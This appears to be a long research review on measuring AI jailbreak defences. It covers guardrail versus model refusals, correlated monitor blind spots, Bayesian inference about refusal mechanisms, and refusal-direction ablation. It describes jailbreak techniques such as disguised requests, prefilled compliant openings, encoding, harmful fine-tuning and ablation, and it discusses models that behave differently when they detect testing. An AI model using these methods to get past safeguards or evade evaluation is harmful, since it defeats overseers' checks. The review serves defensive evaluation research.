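The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev assumes that an AI system works by computation and that prompts are strings of text with no limit on length. He also assumes that a policy makes infinitely many prompts unacceptable, since an attacker can always lengthen one by adding harmless text. A "checker" represents the guardrails, and it accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. The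 proof has four steps:

1. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n".
2. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Suppose that the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all unacceptable prompts and all proofs until the checker accepted a pair, and output that prompt.
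4. Apart from the number n, the search program has a fixed length, so for a large n it is much shorter than n. A short program would then have output a prompt that no short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

The unprovable statement, however, is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. To conclude that some harmful prompt will get through, Vassilev needs a step that connects program length to harmfulness, and the proof in his 2025 preprint doesn't contain one. A filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but nobody could jailbreak the system behind it, so the conclusion can't hold for all guardrails unless the system must also answer some requests. Vassilev's definition of alignment includes that condition, but his proof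 doesn't use it.

Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. In one of its two cases, short programs can output every unacceptable prompt, so the statement about program length is false. He counts the checker's failure to verify this statement as satisfying the theorem, although a checker should reject a false statement.

The Institute's record of breaking every system it tested is therefore better support for expecting more jailbreaks than the theorem is. Even if Vassilev's conclusion is correct, it establishes only that successful prompts exist. It sets no limit on how rare they are or how long an attacker would need to find one, so it applies both to a system that can be broken in 10 minutes and to one that would withstand a century of attacks. The theorem applies equally to the oldest and newest versions of Anthropic's classifiers,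 so it can't show whether the newer one is harder to break. It is also compatible with any upper bound above zero on the failure rate.

Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't provide a method for finding attacks, and that developers can make attackers' work harder by finding and blocking new attacks. According to NIST, he recommends constant red teaming, regular updates and preparation for quick recovery when an attack succeeds. The practical aim is to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have, and only measurements of attackers' effort can show whether a developer has achieved this.

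## Which component produced the refusal

A refusal rate for a whole system counts both the prompts that a guardrail blocked and those that the model declined. A company that replaces its model but keeps its guardrail needs to know how much of the old rate will remain.

### Separating guardrail blocks from model refusals

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated guardrail blocks from the model's own refusals in systems they ran themselves. When their guardrail blocks a prompt, the system returns a fixed message and never queries the model, so no refusal can come from both. They counted blocks by searching the stored responses for exact copies of that message, and used an AI judge to identify the model's own refusals among the rest. The guardrail's share is the number of blocks divided by total refusals.

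The main experiment used WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, to screen requests to two small open-weight models that also accept images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. In some tests, the attack disguised each request as a programming task or formal logic.

| What the guardrail received | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
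|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two settings can occur in a deployed system. In the third, the testers gave the guardrail the plain request from the benchmark, while the model still received the disguised one whenever the guardrail let a prompt through. This can't happen in deployment because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also send the plain version. The attack success rate was 1%, compared with 25% to 48% when the guardrail received what the attacker sent. Zhang and colleagues argue that all three settings would have the same description in a typical results table, so a reader could mistake the lower rate for a better guardrail.

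The first setting was also the only one whose requests were not disguised. This doesn't affect the guardrail's share, since WildGuard received the same placeholder every time.

Testers can create the third setting by accident. The reference software that Zhang and colleagues examined fills every stage of a defence from a single prompt field, so it can't distinguish the attacker's text from the original request. A widely used benchmark stores both texts without marking which is which. Apart from the gap in their own experiments, the researchers found no published result that this had inflated.

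The researchers thought of this analysis only after collecting the first data, which made it easier to find a pattern by chance. They then registered predictions and confirmed them on 20 new combinations of model, guardrail and setting. Repeating the tests with disguised requests also gave nearly the same counts.

### Telling a blind guardrail from an inaccurate one

WildGuard blocked none of the image requests, which could mean that it judges images badly or that it never receives them. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with harmless requests. They also tested Llama Guard 3, which reads only text, and GuardReasoner-VL, which reads text and images. The table shows how many of 100 requests each guardrail blocked.

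| Guardrail and location of the request | Harmful | Harmless but easily mistaken for harmful | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard, image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3, text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3, image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

The two text-only guardrails blocked none of the 300 image requests, whatever the image contained. An inaccurate guardrail would probably have blocked at least a few. The software dropped the image before calling these two, so better training on harmful text wouldn't have helped. In a company's closed system, the same results wouldn't show whether the guardrail never received the image or received it and ignored it.

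The harmless requests also show that GuardReasoner-VL doesn't simply block every image. But in closing the gap, it does block most of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The overall refusal rates would have hidden most of the difference between the guardrails. When harmful requests were in images, InternVL3 with a text-only guardrail refused 91 of 100, but the guardrail issued none of those refusals. The system with GuardReasoner-VL refused all 100, and GuardReasoner-VL issued 99 of those refusals.

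### Refusals issued and failures prevented

The guardrail's share measures how many refusals it issued, not how many failures it prevented. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also report results without a guardrail. Testers can measure the prevented failures by removing the guardrail and counting the additional harmful answers.

WildGuard blocked all 100 plain-text harmful requests before they reached either model, so its share of the refusals was 100% in both systems. Without it, InternVL3 gave 5 harmful answers and Pixtral gave 45, so the same blocks prevented nine times as many failures in Pixtral's system.

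A component can also prevent failures without issuing any refusals. SemanticSmooth is a defence that rewords the prompt several ways and selects among the resulting answers by majority vote. It never blocks anything, yet it reduced the success rate of the programming disguise against InternVL3 from 57% to 2%. Counting blocks would miss the effect of a defence like this, so testers have to compare results with and without the component.

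The invented test record shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose the logs for the 520 fixed prompts show 410 guardrail blocks and 110 model refusals. The testers rerun the same prompts without the guardrail and get 30 harmful answers. If the model refuses the same 110 prompts again, the results are as follows.

| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
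| Model refuses by itself | 380 | 110 | 490 |
| Model answers | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 410 | 110 | 520 |

The guardrail issued 79% of the refusals but prevented only 30 failures, because the model would have refused the other 380 blocked prompts. The model issued the remaining 21% and prevented up to 110 failures, depending on how many of the 110 prompts it refused would have been answered by a model without refusal training. The model may therefore have prevented more failures than the guardrail.

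The two contributions don't add up to 520 because either component alone would have stopped the remaining 380 prompts. The guardrail's contribution also depends on the model behind it. If the model answered everything, the same 410 blocks would prevent 410 failures.

The figure of 30 comes from a single rerun, and results can change between runs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated tests on different days with the same setup, attack success rates differed by up to 10 percentage points, with a median difference of 2. A 10-point difference would equal 52 of the 520 prompts, more than the guardrail's measured contribution.

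Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a similar gap in real safeguards. They sent 800 adversarial prompts to Llama 2. A probe that reads the model's activations blocked 514 of them, but hardly any of those would have succeeded. A simple detector of unusual text blocked only 295, but more of those would have succeeded.

### When layers miss the same prompts

Developers often add several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. In the invented record of 520 prompts, the guardrail let 110 through and the model by itself answered 30. If these failures were independent, about six prompts would have got past both (520 × 110/520 × 30/520). None did, so on these prompts each component stopped everything the other missed.

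If the model and the guardrail had shared a blind spot, all 30 prompts that the model answers could have been among the 110 that the guardrail lets through. In that case, the guardrail would still have blocked 410 prompts but prevented no failures.

Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two layers that receive the same prompts. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of prompts that get past each layer, and r is the correlation between their failures, then:

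share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each let 10% through, together they let through 1% when their failures are independent, 5.5% when the correlation between their failures is 0.5, and 10% when they always fail together, in which case the second layer adds nothing.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports that safety monitors and the model both tend to miss harmful requests that are worded indirectly. Karne wrote blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the aim the same, and sent each version eight times to the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B-IT. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once.

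Karne also ran the requests through seven monitors (four that read text and three that read the model's activations), each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. All seven flagged fewer requests as the wording became less blunt. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the indirect requests that the model refused but only 4% of those it answered, where the monitor could have prevented a failure.

The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. The best single monitor missed 153 of these, and the worst missed 321. Combining monitors helped little, since 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than independent monitors would. All seven together missed 184 when Karne limited them to flagging 1% of harmless prompts combined. Each monitor needs a stricter threshold to stay within a shared limit, which can lose more detections than the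 extra monitors add.

Training can reduce this blind spot. Karne trained one guardrail on blunt, direct and indirect versions of both harmful and harmless requests. Among indirect requests kept out of training, it then detected 89% of those the model answers, up from 24%. The study used only single English messages, and language models wrote the different versions, so real attackers' wording could give different results.

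### Seven safeguards on one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how much layering safeguards helps against an adaptive attacker. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and ran an automated attack that searched for new prompts against each configuration. The table gives the share of 300 attempts that an AI judge graded as successful.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Each of the five weakest, alone | 72–75% |
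| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt, alone | 65% |
| These six together | 57% |
| Guardrail classifier, alone | 3% |
| All seven together | 2% |

Multiplying the success rates of the first six safeguards would predict a combined rate of about 14%, far below the measured 57%. One reason is that each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying the rates counts them six times.

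A more careful estimate, which counts only the requests on which all six safeguards failed when tested separately, is 47%, still too low. Randomness in the attack probably explains part of the difference, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between safeguards. An attack that succeeds on a request in one run may fail in the next, so requiring success in several separate runs lowers the estimate even if the safeguards do nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar gap, 65% against 72%, for a pair of filters that blocked almost none of the attack's prompts and so had little opportunity to interact.

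The study doesn't establish that these safeguards share a particular flaw. The overlap between any two safeguards' failures was not noticeably greater than the overlap between two runs of the attack with no safeguard. Some requests were easier to get answered whichever safeguard was used, and among the six weaker safeguards, this difference in difficulty accounted for about 71% of the association between their failures.

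The classifier's effect also depended on the attack. In a second attack, a language model rewrote its prompts after reading the target's replies. This attack succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard and 19% with the classifier. The classifier lowered the success rate by 71 points against the first attack but only three against the second, even though the second used about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. These results come from one small, older model, and newer systems may behave differently.

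### How to assign credit

Testers who control the system can measure each component's contribution with the following steps:

1. **Keep component logs.** For every prompt, record exactly what each component received, its verdict and the final response. Empty responses need their own category. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic's filter returned nothing for 82% to 93% of requests disguised as programming tasks. Their judge counted these as refusals, although the model had not written them.
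2. **Record verdicts without blocking.** Let the guardrail give its verdict but send the prompt to the model anyway, in a closed test environment. This shows where the two overlap without a separate rerun.
3. **Run each component alone, then remove each from the full system.** Both tests are necessary because overlapping components can each look dispensable. In the invented record, removing the guardrail causes 30 failures and removing the model's refusals causes at most 110, but removing both could cause 520.
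4. **Change one factor at a time.** The factor might be the wording, the threshold or the text that one component receives. Zhang and colleagues did this with ECSO, a defence that checks the model's answer for harm and, if necessary, writes a new one. They expected that giving the plain request to the harm check would matter most, but it made no significant difference. Giving it to the stage that writes the new answer reduced attack success from 48% to 30% on one model and from 52% to 26% on the other.
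5. **Test harmless requests on the complete system.** Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests when they counted any refusal by an individual safeguard. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.
6. **Repeat the comparison with new attacks.** Rerunning old prompts shows what a component did against those prompts. An attacker facing the system without that component would search for different ones.

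Outside testers usually can't see the logs or switch components off. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hackett and Garraghan, who used response times, status codes and writing style to distinguish guardrail blocks from model refusals. Their method scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, after they had probed each system to learn its patterns. An outside tester could use this method to estimate how many refusals the guardrail issued, but would still need a version of the system without the guardrail to measure how many failures the guardrail prevented.

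## Why one test record fits several mechanisms

Outside testers often have only the test record. To infer from it why a system refuses, they have to compare how probable each candidate mechanism makes the recorded outcomes. If two mechanisms make those outcomes equally probable, the record gives no reason to prefer either.

### The likelihood argument

A candidate mechanism, once someone states it precisely enough, implies a probability of refusal for every possible prompt. The likelihood of the record under that candidate is the probability that such a system would produce exactly the recorded outcomes. If the responses are independent of each other, testers calculate it by multiplying one number per prompt: the probability of refusal where the system refused, and 1 minus that probability where the attack succeeded. Bayes' rule then compares two candidates, A and B:

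odds of A against B after the test = odds before the test × (likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B)

The formula doesn't include how A and B work internally or what they predict for untested prompts. If both give the same probability of refusal for every tested prompt, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Testing a million more prompts on which A and B also agree wouldn't change the odds either, even if some of the attacks succeeded.

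Adaptive attacks don't solve this problem, because the attacker can't see the mechanism. Given the same earlier responses, the attacker is equally likely to choose a given prompt under A and B, so that probability cancels out of the ratio. Rescoring old responses doesn't help either. Kaur points out that, by a standard result in information theory, relabelling or aggregating results can't make them more informative.

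Test results can favour one mechanism over another if their predictions differ even slightly. If A gives a 99.9% chance of refusal on each prompt and B gives 99.8%, then 520 refusals favour A by a factor of about 1.7, and a larger test would favour it more. But few proposed mechanisms are precise enough to predict refusal rates to a tenth of a percentage point.

### Two gaps between a record and a mechanism

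Candidate mechanisms that would produce the same responses to the tested prompts may still produce different responses to untested ones, such as requests in another language. Testers can distinguish between these mechanisms by sending prompts for which the expected responses differ.

Two mechanisms can also give the same answer to every possible prompt but compute it differently. For example, a developer could put a filter in front of a model, then train a second model to imitate the filtered system perfectly. The first system would refuse because of the filter and the second because of its own weights, but no one could tell them apart by prompting them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively and found several different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly.

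This second gap matters when someone changes the system. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, retrained a safety-trained Llama 2 model on 100 harmful examples. After six small updates, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Such retraining could destroy the imitating model's refusals but would leave a separate filter untouched.

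Extensive testing can fail to close even the first gap if every test shares a feature that real use doesn't always have. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails beside the lava, but only half of the layouts after deployment do. Three agents could pass the test: one that avoids lava, one that just follows guardrails, and one that takes a dangerous shortcut whenever guardrails are sparse. Testing them on another thousand layouts with guardrails wouldn't distinguish them.

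Santos-Grueiro proves a general version for models that can detect signs of being tested. The proof is short because the theorem assumes that two hypotheses agree throughout the test and differ elsewhere, so its practical importance depends on whether such models exist. Santos-Grueiro built one by training a small Llama model to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. Ordinary training can therefore produce such a model, but the experiment doesn't show that any commercial model is like this.

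Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change between testing and use:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information)

The information is how much the model's entire input reveals about whether the model is being tested, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). The difference is the largest gap between testing and use in the overall probability of any kind of response, such as a refusal. If the information is 0.005 nats, refusal rates in testing and in use can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Testers can therefore narrow the gap between testing and use by making their tests harder to distinguish from real use, but this would still not reveal why the model refuses.

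### Four candidates for the invented record

In the invented test record, the system refused all 520 fixed prompts, but one of five experts found a prompt that worked. Suppose the tester has no component logs and considers four explanations for the refusals.

| Candidate | What produces a refusal |
|---|---|
| Text filter | A separate component blocks prompts whose text resembles known attacks |
| Surface wording | Training has tied the model's refusals to alarming words and familiar templates |
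| Represented harm | The model internally represents the request as harmful and refuses for that reason |
| Opening words | Training has made the model likely to begin with a refusal, and the rest of the response follows from that beginning |

If each of the four candidate mechanisms gives a 99.9% chance of refusal on every fixed prompt, the likelihood of refusals on all 520 prompts is about 59% under each mechanism. A tester who gave each mechanism a 25% probability before the test would still give each one 25% afterward.

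Suppose the expert's successful prompt made the same request without the usual alarming words. The chances of success below are illustrative.

| Candidate | Probability before | Chance that the rewording succeeds | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Surface wording | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Represented harm | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Opening words | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

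The tester calculates the last column by multiplying the two columns before it and dividing each product by the total of the products, 0.30. The success favours the text filter and surface wording over the other two candidates by a factor of five. A second, independent success of the same kind would raise the text filter and surface wording to about 48% each. They would stay tied however many rewordings succeeded, because both give the same chance of success.

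This calculation must also include the failed attempts. If the system had refused four rewordings before the fifth worked, the likelihood of that sequence would be 0.5⁵, or 0.031, under either the text filter or surface wording, and 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.066, under either represented harm or opening words. The evidence would then favour represented harm and opening words by about two to one. A report that described only the successful prompt would lead readers to the opposite conclusion.

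To distinguish the text-filter explanation from the surface-wording one, the tester needs a prompt for which they predict different results. The tester could put the request in an image, which a text-only filter never receives but the model may be able to read. In an ideal case, three tests would separate all four candidate mechanisms.

| Test with a harmful request | Text filter | Surface wording | Represented harm | Opening words |
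|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | Answers | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Usual wording, inside an image | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Usual wording, with a compliant start to the response already supplied | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |

Real results would be less clear, because the model might misread the image or refuse for two reasons at once. The probabilities above assume that exactly one candidate is correct, but a system could have both a filter and a model that reacts to surface wording. "Opening words" also describes how a refusal takes effect rather than what triggers it, so it could be true alongside either of the other training-based explanations. A fuller list would include these combinations, and more of its entries would fit the record equally well.

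### Why successful jailbreaks are ambiguous too

It is hard to tell from a jailbreak which mechanism it defeated, because two influential explanations of why jailbreaks work account for some of the same attacks.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways. With competing objectives, the model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly conflicts with its training to refuse. An attacker can exploit this by dictating how the response must begin. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. With mismatched generalisation, the model has abilities that its safety training never covered. For example, it may have learned to read encoded messages during its original training but never seen an encoded request that it was supposed to refuse.

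Qi and colleagues explained the attacks on the start of the response differently. They argued that safety training is "shallow", meaning that it mostly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a response. They first gave 330 harmful requests to models with no safety training. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but the rate fell to as little as 2.1% when the researchers started its responses with a refusal phrase. For Google's Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The safety-trained Gemma, with no phrase supplied, gave harmful answers to 2.1%, so a test that recorded only harmful answers could have made the version without safety training look slightly safer when it was given the phrase.

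The trained and untrained models' predictions differed mainly in the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Supplying the beginning of a harmful answer raised the trained models' rate of harmful continuations from near zero to over 50%.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Competition between objectives could explain why the model accepts a compliant beginning, and shallow training could explain why the model doesn't correct it later in the response. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the system in the same way but propose different computations. Wei's and Qi's teams describe different parts of the problem, so evidence for one explanation isn't automatically evidence against the other.

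One result from Wei and colleagues seems to fit both explanations. With GPT-4, an attack that encoded both the request and the response worked on 11 of 32 requests. Encoding only the request worked on three, and encoding only the response on two. If unfamiliar input were the whole explanation, encoding the response as well should have added little. They suggest that the partly decoded beginning of a response guides the model's decision to refuse, which is close to what Qi and colleagues later argued.

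The explanations suggest different repairs. Wei and colleagues thought that ending the competition between objectives might require building human values into a model's original training. Qi and colleagues instead trained models on examples in which a response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, which made the models more resistant to several attacks. This improvement is better evidence for shallow training than the attacks are, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and observed the predicted effect. The extra training may still have helped in some other way.

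Neither explanation is settled for all models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls Wei's account a "prominent hypothesis" and says that the reasons safeguards fail remain insufficiently understood. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats shallow training as a known feature of current models, but describes a different training method, in which the model assesses the request and decides before it responds. This method spreads the effect of training across the assessment. Whether safety training is shallow therefore depends on the developer's method, and findings about Llama 2 may not apply to a new system.

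Research on models' internal activity suggests further possibilities. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while leaving the model's internal judgement of harm largely intact. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), that judgement becomes easier to detect further into a harmful response, so a model with shallow refusals may still recognise harm. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) argues that successful attacks bypass a model's safety features rather than switching them off. In each case, the test record would show only that the attack succeeded.

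Nguyen and colleagues found that repeated sampling could get a model to comply with requests it had refused, and suggested that training makes unsafe behaviour less likely without robustly excluding it. This accurately describes the responses, since the model sometimes refuses and sometimes doesn't. But the same pattern would appear if random variation occasionally produced a compliant opening word, which is how Qi and colleagues explain it, or if the model's judgement of harm were unstable.

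### Can simplicity decide?

When several mechanisms fit the record, it is natural to choose the simplest. In the likelihood argument, this preference for simplicity belongs in the odds set before the test. It justifies giving very low odds to a contrived candidate, such as a model that refuses exactly the 520 tested prompts and answers everything else. Santos-Grueiro's theorem also allows assumptions that limit how a model behaves outside the test. Without some such preference, nobody could learn anything general from a finite test.

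Simplicity is less useful for choosing among the four candidates above, since none of them is contrived. A rule based on alarming words is arguably simpler than a general representation of harm, but it would be less reassuring. Qi and colleagues similarly argue that training took a shortcut because increasing the chance of a refusal phrase was an easy way to satisfy the training objective. People who consider "the model understands harm" the simplest explanation may be judging the length of the sentence rather than the complexity of the mechanism.

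A tester's initial beliefs can also determine which mechanism seems most likely after the test. Suppose a tester starts by giving represented harm a 70% probability and each alternative 10%. After the successful rewording, represented harm is still the most likely at 39%, with the text filter and surface wording at 28% each. A tester who started with equal probabilities would give represented harm only 8%. Both have used the same evidence correctly, so a report that names a likely mechanism should also state the starting probabilities.

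### Does predicting a new attack confirm the explanation?

Wei and colleagues explained existing jailbreaks with two failure modes, then used those failure modes to design new ones. With GPT-4, the best combination of attacks worked on 94% of 32 requests, and then on 93% of another 317 that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. A successful prediction like this deserves more credit than an after-the-fact explanation because it could have failed.

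How much a successful prediction supports an explanation depends on what rival explanations predicted. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims to validate mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually, on the reasoning that a combination is further from anything in safety training. But the competing-objectives explanation also predicts success if the combination puts more pressure on the model to comply, and the shallow-training explanation predicts it if any part of the combination gets the model to start its reply by complying. If all three give the combined attack an 80% chance, its success leaves the odds between them unchanged. It does count against the idea that combining attacks makes no difference. If that idea gives a 20% chance, success multiplies the odds of each of the other three against it by four.

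Finding strong attacks also doesn't require the right theory. On the 317 requests, a role-play prompt taken from a public website worked 86% of the time on GPT-4, as often as the second-best combination that Wei and colleagues had designed. They say such prompts also exploit competing objectives. That may be true, but an explanation that covers both attacks designed to test it and attacks other people found by trial and error needs to rule out some possible results.

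Failed predictions are also hard to interpret. Dictating the beginning of the response worked on seven of the 32 requests with GPT-4 but on none with Claude v1.3. This doesn't refute the hypothesis of competing objectives, because Anthropic may have trained Claude against such prompts. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment tests a hypothesis together with background assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't show which of them is wrong. For commercial models, those assumptions include details of training that companies keep secret. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their evidence as "indirect confirmation".

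### Eliminating rivals with matched prompts

A better approach is to choose pairs of prompts that differ in one feature and for which the candidate mechanisms predict different results. Wei and colleagues did this with two of their attacks on GPT-4. One attack told the model to begin its response with a compliant phrase. When they replaced that phrase with a neutral greeting, successes fell from seven of 32 to two. The other attack gave the model rules discouraging the usual refusal phrases. When they reversed those rules, successes fell from eight to none. The second result is hard to attribute to chance, but the first is weaker evidence because it is a difference of only five requests.

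These comparisons make it unlikely that just any extra instructions of similar length would have worked. But they don't distinguish competing objectives from shallow training, because both explanations predict that the beginning of the response matters.

Harmless prompts can separate other explanations. *Jailbroken* reports that Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request in the role-play attacks, and that it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play. The role-play alone was therefore enough to cause a refusal, so the refusals of harmful requests are not good evidence that the model recognised harm. The result would be stronger with more than one harmless request.

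A recent benchmark result needs the same kind of test to explain it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised by 11 jailbreak techniques. On average, the disguises raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) responded unsafely less often to the disguised requests than to the plain ones.

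Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons and say their results don't distinguish between them. They suggest that future work might separately test refusals caused by a jailbreak's form and those caused by the harmful request inside it. One way is to put harmless requests into the same jailbreaks. In a clear case, this would produce the following results.

| Explanation | Harmful request in disguise | Harmless request in disguise |
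|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the harm | Refusal | Useful answer |
| The model recognises the form of the jailbreak | Refusal | Refusal |
| The model can't understand the disguise | Confused or irrelevant reply | Confused or irrelevant reply |
| The judge can't understand the response | Harmful answer that the judge scores as safe | Useful answer |

Testers would need to record confused replies separately from refusals, because either can lower the rate of harmful answers. In *Jailbroken*, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to 3% of encoded requests, compared with 34% for GPT-4. It clearly refused 6%, and 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. The MLCommons results show a similar pattern across attacks. Encoding was among the least successful techniques, and Maple and colleagues caution that this may reflect a failure to understand the requests.

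The judge's errors are harder to rule out as an explanation. On responses that people had labelled, the MLCommons judge wrongly marked 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. If those rates applied to the whole benchmark, the judge would have marked at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe, but it marked only 18.65% of the responses to disguised requests. The labelled responses must therefore have been unusually difficult to judge, and the judge's real error rates for the three puzzling models are unknown. To estimate them, people would have to read a sample of those models' responses to both the plain and the disguised requests.

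Matched prompts can rule out a simple explanation without identifying the correct one. Zhao and colleagues removed the formatting markers that normally follow a user's message and left the harmful request unchanged. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. They counted refusals by searching for common phrases, so some responses not counted as refusals may have been unhelpful rather than harmful. Still, if these models refused solely because the request was harmful, removing the markers should have made no difference.

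Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models don't form a refusal until they process the markers. Another possibility is that a message without markers looks unlike anything in safety training, so the training carries over poorly. Both explanations predict fewer refusals without the markers, so the drop in the refusal rate can favour one only if they predict drops of different sizes.

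## What evidence from inside the model adds

When prompts can't separate two explanations of a refusal, researchers with access to the model itself can read its activations just before it refuses, change them, and see whether the refusal disappears. Such experiments are part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field.

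### Four ways to look inside

A language model processes tokens through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each vector has 1,536 numbers in one small Qwen model and 5,120 in a larger one. Many researchers suspect that a concept such as harm or humour corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. If so, prompts that involve the concept should produce vectors that lie further along that direction.

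| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to predict something, such as whether a request is harmful, from the activations | The information is present | Whether the model uses it |
| Ablation | Remove a component or direction while the model runs | The model needs it for the behaviour, under the tested conditions | Whether the removal damaged something else as well |
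| Steering | Add a direction to the activations | The addition is enough to produce the behaviour | Whether the model normally produces it that way |
| Activation patching | Copy activations from one run into another | The copied activations are enough to bring the behaviour with them, or the model needed the ones they replaced | Whether any disruption at that point would have the same effect |

A probe might reliably detect that a request is in French, even if the language has no influence on whether the model refuses. Barez and colleagues note that many probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a great deal of information in models' activations, and that researchers still need to be careful about what they infer from its presence.

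Whether a component is needed for a refusal is also a separate question from whether it is enough to cause one. If two components can each cause a refusal alone, neither is needed, just as a guardrail and a model can each stop the same prompt.

### A single refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used ablation and steering on 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They found a candidate direction for each model by subtracting one average from another:

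r = average of x over harmful requests − average of x over harmless requests

Here x is the activation vector at one layer and one token position, and each average covers 128 requests. This is the difference-in-means method. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has the same direction and a length of 1. To remove the direction from an activation, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

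x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

If each token had only two numbers, r̂ could be (0.6, 0.8) and x could be (5, 10). The dot product r̂ · x is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, and subtracting 11r̂ from x gives x′ = (−1.6, 1.2). The dot product of r̂ and x′ is zero, so x′ has no component along r̂. Arditi and colleagues did this subtraction at every layer and token so that later layers couldn't put the direction back.

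They calculated r at every layer and at each formatting marker after the user's message. They then used a separate set of requests to choose the candidate that best prevented refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while changing little else. This selection favours a direction that works on those requests, so they used new requests for the final tests.

Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far less often and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model asked about the health benefits of yoga declined to answer, saying yoga "can be dangerous". Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed after the removal, so the models hadn't stopped refusing simply because they were broken.

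The results were less clear for Llama 2. With the direction removed, the 70-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 62.9% of 159 HarmBench requests without the default system prompt, but only 4.4% with it. For the largest Qwen model, the system prompt made almost no difference (78.0% with it, 79.2% without). Something besides this direction therefore seems to have kept Llama 2 from answering when it had the system prompt.

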